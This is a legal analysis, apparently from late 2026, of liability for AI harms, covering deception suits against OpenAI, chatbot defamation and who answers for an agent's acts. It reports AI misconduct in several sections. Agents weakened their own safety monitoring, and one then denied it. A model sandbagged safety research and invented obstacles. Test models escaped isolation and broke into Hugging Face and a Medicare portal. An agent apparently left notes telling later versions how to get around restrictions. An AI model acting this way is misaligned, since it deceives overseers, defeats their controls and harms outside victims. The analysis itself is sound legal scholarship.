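Suppose a developer tests an unreleased agent on security exercises. The agent finds a way onto the open internet, breaks into a stranger's computer, and deletes their files. The developer has not sold the agent, and the victim is not a customer.

A victim who did not buy the product can still bring a claim. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft came loose and the car hit another one. California's Supreme Court held that the people in the other car could rely on strict liability. It reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product or choose a safer one. The EU directive likewise protects any individual harmed by a defective product.

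The lack of a sale is a much bigger obstacle. American strict liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute products, and an internal prototype has not reached the market. The closest road case involved an Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with her family within weeks, so the case never produced a ruling. China's Product Quality Law defines a product as something made for sale and exempts a producer that has not put the product into circulation.

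EU law gives the stranger a slightly better chance. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and liability can begin when the company puts the product into service, meaning its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. If the company already used the agent to maintain its own servers in Dublin, a court could well find that it had put the agent into service. A security exercise is harder to describe as use, because a test is meant to find out whether the agent is fit for use. If the company ran everything in California, there was no first use in the EU, even if the victim lives in Lyon.

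Even a victim who gets past this point may recover little. The directive would cover deleted family photos but not business records. If the agent copied the files without damaging them, the victim would have only a privacy claim under other law. A hospital or a small business would recover nothing under the directive, which compensates only individuals.

The stranger would therefore usually have to sue in negligence and show, for example, that a careful developer would have cut the test environment off from the internet. That may be easy to show in this case. But a developer can use a powerful agent for its own research for months before selling it, and for most of that time strict product liability gives outsiders little or no protection. If the same agent broke into the same computer after the company released it, the victim could at least bring a product liability claim.

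## Deception by companies, by chatbots and by models

Consumer law can apply sooner than strict product liability because it covers what companies tell the public, and AI companies often talk about safety. But much of the recent worry about deception concerns models rather than advertising, and people use the word for three different problems.

| Deception | Who believes something false | Who relies on it | Who gets hurt | Whose knowledge matters in court |
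|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company overstates the safety of its product | Customers, including parents | The same people, when they sign up or let a child do so | Usually the customer or the child | The company's managers and staff, mainly when a court sets penalties |
| A chatbot states a falsehood | The reader | The reader | The reader, or the person the falsehood is about | The company's staff, or for some court orders nobody |
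| A model hides its conduct from the people overseeing it | The developer | The developer, when it keeps using the model or releases it | Perhaps nobody, perhaps outsiders later | Unsettled |

A chatbot can state a falsehood without concealing anything. The Hangzhou chatbot that invented a university campus was simply wrong, whereas an agent that skips a backup and reports it as done has misreported what it did. Courts have plenty of law on companies that mislead, a fair amount on false statements, and almost none on models that mislead their developers.

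### What a US consumer deception claim requires

The Federal Trade Commission set out the usual American test in a policy statement of 1983, and many states apply something similar under their own statutes. It has three elements:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. If the company aims at a particular group, such as teenagers, the court considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
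3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

A government that sues a company over a deceptive claim does not normally have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed the claim. But customers who sue for themselves usually have to prove a loss.

Vague praise does not count as deception. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was, by itself, an opinion that nobody could prove false. Calling a chatbot "safe" is harder to classify because the word is more factual than "better" but doesn't specify safe for whom or from what.

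Uber advertised "the safest ride on the road" and described its background checks on drivers as industry-leading. The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued in 2014, partly because Uber did not check drivers' fingerprints. Under a 2016 settlement, Uber paid $10 million, risked another $15 million if it broke the terms, and agreed to drop the phrase. It did not have to start fingerprinting drivers. A company can often end a deception case by changing its advertising rather than its product.

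### Florida's suit of June 2026

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. News From The States reports that the complaint opens with a line from OpenAI's page on parental controls, "Built with safety in mind", which the state disputes with the words "Not so."

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) challenges several other statements. The table lists some of them beside the state's allegations. No court has made findings on any of these allegations.

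| Statement | Florida's allegation |
|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | The free version has no age check, and parents get alerts only if they and the child link their accounts |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI cut months of testing for GPT-4o to one week so that it could launch a day before Google |
| ChatGPT is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | It invents court cases and gives wrong medical and tax advice |
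| Advertisements show it helping to run a farm and a tamale business | They do not mention that it makes mistakes |

The first two statements are weak grounds for a deception claim. A company can build something with safety in mind and still build it badly, and a mission statement only describes an aim. Altman's line about experts is boastful, but it indicates how far people can trust the answers, which matters a great deal to someone with a medical question.

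Florida has a stronger case where OpenAI promised something a judge can measure. According to the complaint, OpenAI announced that a team working on the control of advanced AI would get 20% of the company's computing power, then gave it 1% or 2%. The state also alleges that OpenAI rushed evaluations that its own safety framework required. Internal records would show whether these allegations are true. Materiality is harder to prove, because few parents choose a homework tool based on how its maker allocates computing power.

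The state quotes OpenAI's own statements to show what the company knew. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes". In April 2025 it admitted that a version of GPT-4o had drifted toward answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The statements are good evidence of wilfulness, but they also help OpenAI a little because they show that it told the public about the problems.

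Florida is seeking several orders, including one to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy group EPIC. OpenAI could obey that order by adopting a new slogan, much as Uber did. The state's separate claims of unfair practices could force bigger changes because they challenge the product itself, including its lack of age checks and the features that encourage compulsive use. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) records that the state also asked for a temporary injunction in September.

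### The eight state suits of 14 October 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share outside lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. But the courts are independent of each other, so nine of them, counting Florida's, may decide under nine different laws whether much the same statements were deceptive.

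The main charge is that OpenAI claimed without good grounds that its products were safe. Nebraska objects that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a tool that "puts safety first", according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The states also dispute that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" and object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app. Another allegation is that OpenAI made people think ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

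Of these, the age ratings look like the best evidence. A parent who sees "12+" in an app store gets a specific claim and may act on it within seconds. If OpenAI's own tests showed that the app often gave 12-year-olds dangerous advice, the rating would be misleading in a way that "safety first" is not.

Arkansas is seeking $10,000 from OpenAI for each violation, and twice that where the victim was elderly or disabled (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The total depends on how the court counts violations. If OpenAI had shown 20 misleading advertisements to 100,000 people in the state, the basic penalty would be $200,000 if each advertisement counted as one violation, or $1 billion if each person did.

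OpenAI answers that no system is perfect and points to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*), which include parental controls and break reminders (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*). Fortune reports that all the incidents in the complaints may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That would not excuse earlier deception, but it could matter to a judge deciding whether OpenAI still needs to be ordered to change anything.

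The attorneys general also cited a Politico interview in which Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, replied, "we refuse to accept that." The remark may offend a jury, but it is odd evidence of deception, because a company that openly predicts harm is not hiding it. The states would answer that few parents read such interviews.

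California's attorney general similarly accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims in November, as part of a wider suit described in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI has reason to take these suits seriously before any judge rules. Fortune reports that Meta's settlement with the states in August cost it $18 billion and committed it to stronger protections for children.

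### Unfair practices law in the EU

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has a similar basic test. A commercial practice is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer, even with accurate information. It must also be likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The relevant facts include a product's risks. Leaving out important information can also be misleading. If a practice is likely to affect a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, such as children, courts judge it from the viewpoint of an average member of that group.

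A company's state of mind matters less under EU consumer law than in Florida. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised that only it could offer rooms in certain hotels on certain dates. Its contracts with the hotels guaranteed this, but the hotels broke them. The Court of Justice held that a false claim of this kind is unfair even if the company took every care to check it. By that reasoning, an AI company could not defend a false safety claim by showing that it had believed its test results.

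European judges and regulators can also require a company to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as false if the proof is missing or too weak. An American state must normally prove that the claim misleads. This difference is large for safety claims because the company holds the tests. A developer should have its evidence ready before advertising a chatbot in Germany as suitable for 12-year-olds. When authorities jointly pursue breaches across several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries.

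### The consumer provisions of the SPC Opinions

The SPC Opinions deal mainly with sellers who use AI to deceive customers. When a seller uses a fake celebrity to commit fraud, Article 55 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law sets punitive damages at three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. A buyer who paid 300 yuan for a supplement endorsed by a fake film star could claim 900 yuan on top of compensation for the loss, and a buyer who paid 100 yuan could claim 500. Chinese courts usually require proof that the seller deceived buyers on purpose, which is easy to show when the seller used a fake film star.

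The rule on algorithmic pricing also concerns something the customer cannot see. A travel app might charge a loyal customer more than a new one for the same room because its algorithm predicts that the loyal customer will pay the higher price. Regulations issued in 2024 had already prohibited businesses from setting different prices under the same conditions without the consumer's knowledge.

Neither rule was written for an AI developer that exaggerates the safety of its own model. A Chinese customer with that complaint would have to use the general law on false advertising or fraud. Proving intent would be a serious obstacle, because a developer that overstates its safety tests may sincerely believe its own claims.

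### The Hamburg order against xAI

When a chatbot itself makes a false statement, the victim is often someone who never used it. In September 2025 the Regional Court in Hamburg ordered xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to stop spreading a false claim made by its chatbot Grok. Grok's account on the social network X had posted that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, received taxpayers' money, but Campact is funded by donations. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because it appeared on an account that xAI runs.

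German law requires fault for damages but not for an order to stop a false statement, so an order against xAI did not depend on anyone there knowing about the post or being careless. This goes further than provision 7 of the SPC Opinions, which makes a provider liable only if it fails to act promptly after a notice. The difference is reasonable, since an order to stop burdens an innocent company much less than damages do.

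The order may be difficult to obey because German injunctions also cover statements with the same core meaning, so xAI cannot comply by blocking one sentence. Each culpable breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. However, the order was preliminary, so the court decided quickly and without a full trial. It also concerned a public post. A court might be less willing to treat a false answer in a private chat as a publication by the company, because only one reader sees it.

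AI summaries at the top of search results are closer to Grok's public posts, because many people see them. In another September 2025 case, a doctors' association asked the Regional Court in Frankfurt to stop a Google AI summary about a cosmetic operation. The court refused because the summary, read as a whole, was not wrong, but it accepted in principle that false summaries from a company as dominant as Google could break competition law.

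### *Walters v. OpenAI* and other false statements

A defamation plaintiff in the United States must prove that a false statement of fact about them reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault and, in many cases, that the statement caused harm. A public figure must also prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was.

The Georgia court in *Walters v. OpenAI* gave other reasons for its decision besides OpenAI's reasonable care. A journalist had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT produced a warning that it could not open the link, then a false summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun rights group. The journalist found within about an hour and a half that the story was untrue, and never published it. The judge held that a reasonable reader in that position would not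 have taken the output as fact. Walters was also a public figure and could not show that anyone at OpenAI had known of the statement, and he admitted that he had suffered no loss.

Walters's suit was therefore an easy case for OpenAI, and it may help later defendants less than they hope. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025. It alleges that an AI summary falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it, and it says that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If that is true, readers believed the summary and acted on it, and the company lost money, whereas in Walters's case no reader was misled and he lost nothing.

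A developer that ignores a complaint about a chatbot's false statement will also find it hard to deny knowing about the error. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot continued to link him falsely to the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 months after he had reported the error. Meta settled that August, so no court ruled on whether his report established knowledge.

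People who lose money by relying on a false statement usually sue for misrepresentation. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The airline had no such policy. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held it liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars. The correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to check one part of the site against another.

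EU consumer law could reach the same result without proof of negligence. In *UPC* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, and as a result he paid two providers at once. The Court of Justice held that giving false information to a single customer can be a misleading commercial practice, even if the mistake was unintentional. The same rule would likely apply to a company whose chatbot gives customers wrong answers about bills or refunds. It would not help a student who gets a wrong answer about Kant from a general chatbot, because that answer does not affect a purchase.

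### OpenAI's findings about its own models

OpenAI has published two recent accounts of models that concealed their conduct from the company. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October. In each, an agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour could be a "benign" kind of excessive persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

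The second account is OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had noticed that the GPT-6 Astra model sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when they gave it safety research. OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks, and it completed about 10% of the graded items when the task description presented the work as safety research and about 16% when the description presented it as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

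The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI concedes that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. Instead, the model did worse work without reporting it, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results, and the company did not find the exact cause.

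### Why no claim fits a model that deceives only its developer

Suppose that an agent weakens a monitor inside a company and denies it, and an engineer discovers this a week later and repairs the damage. Nobody outside has lost anything. A lawyer who looked for a claim would run into a different problem with each one:

- Fraud requires someone who lied and someone else who relied on the lie and lost by it. The company relied on the agent's denial and lost some of an engineer's time, but the agent is not a legal person and has no money. If the law treats the denial as the company's own act, the company has lied to itself.
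- Consumer deception requires a practice that is likely to mislead customers. The agent misled an engineer.
- Negligence and product liability require damage to the person who sues. The danger may have been serious, but the engineer found it in time.
- Breach of contract requires a broken promise to a customer, and no customer had bought this agent's work.

The last answer would be different if the developer sold the model to a university for safety research. The university would be both the deceived party and the one that paid for poor work, but it would struggle to prove that deception caused a particular failure. By OpenAI's averages, 90 of every 100 items presented as safety research failed, and 84 would have failed under the other description. The difference in description accounts for about 6 of the 90 failures, or one in fifteen, while a court normally requires proof that the deception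 more likely than not caused the failure.

A statute can deal with this more directly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, including a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reporting does not compensate anyone, and the catastrophe condition may exclude both of the October cases. Still, the law treats a model's deception of its developer alone as a possible public problem.

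### From a safety promise to a consumer claim

Courts might still reach such behaviour indirectly, through what the company tells its customers. The argument has three premises:

1. The company promises the public that its models are safe.
2. It knows that its models sometimes conceal misconduct.
3. A reasonable customer would understand the promise to exclude such concealment, and would care about it.

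If all three premises are true, the promise is misleading. The third is easy to leave out, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The first premise requires a more specific promise than most of those in the state suits. Little that is discovered later would contradict "built with safety in mind." Claiming that "our monitoring catches agents that exceed their instructions" would be far riskier for a company whose own researchers had found that its monitors mostly missed a type of misconduct. Developers make their most specific statements in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires the largest ones to publish. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

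OpenAI's publications make the second premise easy to prove, at least for some models and from some date. A company generally cannot defend itself by arguing that its safety researchers knew and its marketing staff did not, because the law usually treats what employees learn in their work as known to the company. Timing is a bigger problem, because Florida and the eight states all sued before OpenAI published either account and could not use them in their original complaints. The new findings also cannot by themselves show that OpenAI knew of the problem when it made a promise in 2025, and a gap in GPT-6 Astra is poor evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not matter much that OpenAI cannot explain the behaviour or thinks some of it is benign, because a customer who is told that an agent reports honestly is misled whatever the reason for a false report.

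The third premise is the weakest for ordinary users of ChatGPT. A parent wants to know how the chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager, and would probably not choose a different one because of poor results on safety research. But a small business owner who gives an agent access to the company's email and bank account depends on the agent's reports, and would very much want to know that a similar agent had denied its own actions. Consumer statutes in some states, including Florida, protect businesses as well as individuals. The argument is therefore most promising against a company that sells agents with specific claims about honesty or monitoring.

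### Does this punish companies for publishing safety findings?

A developer could object that this argument uses its own disclosures as evidence against it. In their suits, Florida already cites the GPT-4 report and the admission about GPT-4o, and the eight states cite what OpenAI disclosed about an agent that broke into another company's systems in July. A competitor that ran no tests and published nothing would give an attorney general much less to quote. Lawyers may therefore advise their clients to look for fewer problems.

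The states can reply that they object only to what OpenAI promised. OpenAI can publish everything it learns about its models so long as its advertising does not contradict those findings. A company that stays silent also risks liability, because an omission can be deceptive and discovery can expose internal test results. A company that avoided testing may still be liable for what it should have known. Each published finding makes it easier to prove what competitors should have known, since they can no longer say that nobody had thought of the problem.

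The reply is legally convincing, but discovery cannot produce the results of a test that nobody ran, and an attorney general may not know which test to ask about. It is uncertain whether lawsuits discourage disclosure. In August, as Republican attorneys general were telling OpenAI to preserve its records of the July incident, the company promised to "publish our findings publicly", according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. It published the account of weakened monitoring six days after the eight states sued, and the one on covert underperformance two weeks after that. Those dates suggest that the suits did not stop OpenAI from publishing, though outsiders cannot see what it or its competitors decided not to publish.

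In American courts, plaintiffs generally cannot use a company's later repairs to prove negligence or a product defect, because that might discourage companies from making repairs. Most courts do not extend this protection to reports about what went wrong. For air accidents, Congress barred the National Transportation Safety Board's reports, including their conclusions about the cause, from suits for damages, but victims can still use the facts that investigators collected. A comparable rule for AI could keep a developer's published analysis out of court while leaving its logs and test results available. It would have to cover penalties as well as damages to affect the state suits, and it should not protect the developer's advertising.

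## Whose act it is when an AI agent causes harm

An AI agent can break into a computer or spend someone's money without any person having chosen that action. The victim cannot sue the agent, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. A court therefore has to decide attribution, which means whether what the agent did counts as the act of a person or company and, if so, which one.

Attribution is a separate issue from cause and fault. Suppose a travel company's AI agent buys a customer a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month. The purchase caused the loss, and if the company tested the agent thoroughly, it was not at fault. Who pays for the ticket still depends on whether the purchase counts as the customer's act or the company's.

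A claimant who can prove carelessness may not need to attribute the agent's act to the company. If the travel company released the agent without testing it, the customer can sue over the release, which was the company's own act. Attribution matters most for contracts and for statutes that apply only to whoever performed a particular act, such as accessing a computer.

### Tool, representative or hazard

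The simplest approach is to treat the agent as a tool, so that whatever it does is the act of its user. American law mostly does this for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract that no human has reviewed. A federal statute of 2000 adds that the software's action must be "legally attributable" to the person it is supposed to bind, but does not define when an action meets that test. Under Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system binds the party that uses the system. These rules suit a program that reorders printer paper, but they are harder to defend when an agent does something its user neither requested nor could have expected.

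A court could also compare the AI agent to a representative, such as an employee. (American lawyers call any such representative an "agent".) An employer must usually pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk sailor returning to a Coast Guard ship in a New York dry dock turned some wheels on the dock's wall, which flooded the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and damaged the dock. Although the sailor was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, the federal appeals court in New York made the government pay, because some damage by returning sailors was a normal risk of keeping a crew there.

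That reasoning would work well for a company that runs thousands of agents and knows that a few will misbehave. But under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law on representatives, a computer program cannot be a representative, so a judge would have to extend the rule by analogy.

The remaining approach treats the agent as a hazard that its keeper must contain. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Britain's House of Lords held the owner liable, though he had not been careless himself, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. Many countries have a similar rule for animals. Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes an animal's keeper liable for injuries it causes, but a farmer with a herding dog can avoid liability by proving that he took care.

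An agent that escapes a test environment is more like the water in *Rylands* than like a tool. No court appears to have applied the strict liability rule from that case to software, though, and Chinese judges could not do so without a statute.

### Promises made by chatbots

The first disputes were about what AI systems said. When Jake Moffatt claimed a bereavement discount that Air Canada's chatbot had described, the airline answered that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, according to PYMNTS. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or the chatbot.

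The Hangzhou Internet Court, by contrast, refused to treat a chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan as its provider's. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Air Canada had put its chatbot on the website to tell customers about fares, while the Chinese provider had not used its general-purpose chatbot to make offers to anyone. Rivers also ordered compensation for misleading information, so he did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a binding promise. Article 48 would make it much harder for a Chinese airline that sold tickets through a chatbot to disown the chatbot's offers.

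Neither decision held the chatbot itself responsible. The SPC Opinions take the same position for all of China. AI bears no responsibility, so a judge has to look for a developer, provider or user who does. This rules out Air Canada's excuse, but the judge must still decide which of them is responsible.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, rather than the employers he had applied to. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

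American discrimination law covers employers and their "agents", meaning representatives. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, held that Workday could be an agent if employers had handed it the job of rejecting candidates, as the plaintiff, Mobley, alleges. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a human recruiter, and warned that doing so could "gut" the discrimination laws.

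The representative in this ruling is Workday the company, not its software, so Lin did not have to extend the law on who can represent someone else. The ruling matters because it can make a vendor liable alongside its customers when the vendor's system takes over one of their decisions. It should not make a company that sells spreadsheets liable, even if an employer uses one to sort applicants by age, because the employer still makes the decision.

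In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so the group could be very large. No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone, and no trial appears to have taken place.

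### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A federal appeals court has since applied the tool approach to an AI agent. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon sued in November 2025 (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026) and in March 2026 won an injunction that kept the assistant out of customers' accounts. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that also lets victims sue, and on a similar California law.

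On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the opinion in detail. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. Because the assistant is a tool, they concluded that the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon.

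When a shopper gives Perplexity's assistant a task, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click. Those servers never contact Amazon's. The court held that Perplexity does not enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

The ruling depends heavily on this design. Many agents instead run in a browser on the developer's servers, so the developer's machines contact the website. Amazon would have a better argument against the developer of such an agent, especially after telling it to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook demanded in writing that it stop, even though users had shared their passwords with the company. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon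 Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their holding.

The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws, and sent the case back to the trial court. On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service, but it would then be enforcing those terms against its own customers, which few retailers want to do.

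A shopper who tells an agent to buy a kettle on Amazon intends it to access Amazon, so it is fair to treat that access as the shopper's act. It would be much less fair to treat a break-in as the shopper's act if the agent had hacked the kettle manufacturer's price database to look for a discount.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent moved through several groups of computers over a weekend and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and found no sign that the agent had altered its public models or datasets. It had detected the break-in itself, with the help of AI, and reported it to law enforcement,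 but did not yet know whose model the agent ran on.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. It had been testing how well they could attack computer systems and had left out some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, which OpenAI has since deactivated. The models had also used publicly exposed login details to access accounts on four other services.

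If OpenAI had not come forward, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue, because an AI agent's activity may give its victim no clue about who was running it.

The companies and the states give slightly different accounts of how the attack was discovered. Hugging Face's staff had already begun containing it when OpenAI contacted them. OpenAI says that its security team also discovered the unusual activity, but does not say when. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues alleged that OpenAI learned of its own role only after Hugging Face had detected the break-in and told the FBI. The order of events would matter in a negligence case, because a developer that cannot tell when its agent has left the test environment will struggle to show that it was supervising the test properly.

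CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, disclosed that their systems had taken unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests.

### The Australian Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face break-in, another OpenAI agent entered a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the site publishes statistics and that the agent reached both public and non-public files.

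The agent got in on 18 June, and OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. According to press reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI found the access in mid-August while reviewing older tests because of the Hugging Face incident, and then sent a short email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency responsible for Medicare payments informed Australia's cyber intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes further delays within the Australian government.

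The direct harm seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody was believed to have lost personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

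The Medicare case may be harder for a court than the July case, in which OpenAI's staff had told the models to attack computers, though not Hugging Face's. The agent in the Medicare case had a research task and no obvious reason to attack anything, so it is harder to describe the break-in as something its user asked for.

### What the American states have done

In their letter of 3 August, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including everything about earlier break-ins by its models. They also demanded that OpenAI stop all tests in which models attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely. They cited press reports of earlier warning signs, such as notes in which an agent had apparently explained to later versions how to get around OpenAI's internal restrictions.

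The letter was not a court order, so OpenAI did not have to obey it. Alabama went further on 24 August and issued a subpoena, a formal demand for documents. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) cites the state's consumer protection laws as the legal basis.

Of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, Iowa went furthest on agents. Bernard and Hendrix found that Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of them. According to Fortune, OpenAI responded that it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

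A claim about testing helps Iowa because the state does not need to persuade a judge that any of the 17,000 recorded events was OpenAI's act. People at OpenAI decided to run the test and chose which safeguards to leave out and how to isolate the models, and nobody disputes that those decisions were the company's own. Iowa will find it harder to connect them to consumers in the state, since the break-in was at another company, Hugging Face.

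No court appears to have ruled on either incident by early December 2026. California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" in its suit of 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). That suit is also undecided.

### Laws that require intent

The laws against hacking were written for human hackers, so they may not fit a break-in by an AI agent. To win damages under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Hugging Face would have to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which should be easy for a company that had to rebuild compromised machines. It would also have to show that someone intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation.

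Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a judge could well hold that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, because OpenAI was the agent's user as well as its developer. But that would not establish that OpenAI intended the access. Its engineers wanted the models to attack targets inside the test environment and wrongly believed that the models could not get out. Any aims the models had cannot supply the missing intent, because the court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* read the law as covering persons.

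Australia's Criminal Code raises the same difficulty. Its offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. If OpenAI's staff learned of the Medicare access only in August, they almost certainly did not intend it in June.

Courts have sometimes filled this kind of gap by asking what the programmer knew or intended. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the seller had taken advantage of an obvious mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. He had set the high price as a precaution and had not expected anyone to pay it by mistake, so the trades stood. This approach works for a program that does exactly what its code specifies.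 But nobody wrote the step in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so a judge would have no programmer's plan to examine.

German and Chinese criminal law define intent more broadly than American law does, and can include foreseeing a possible result and accepting it. A developer that trusted its test environment has not accepted a break-in. A developer that reran the test knowing that the environment leaked would be at much greater risk of conviction. American prosecutors would usually call rerunning the test recklessness, which is not enough under a law that requires intentional access.

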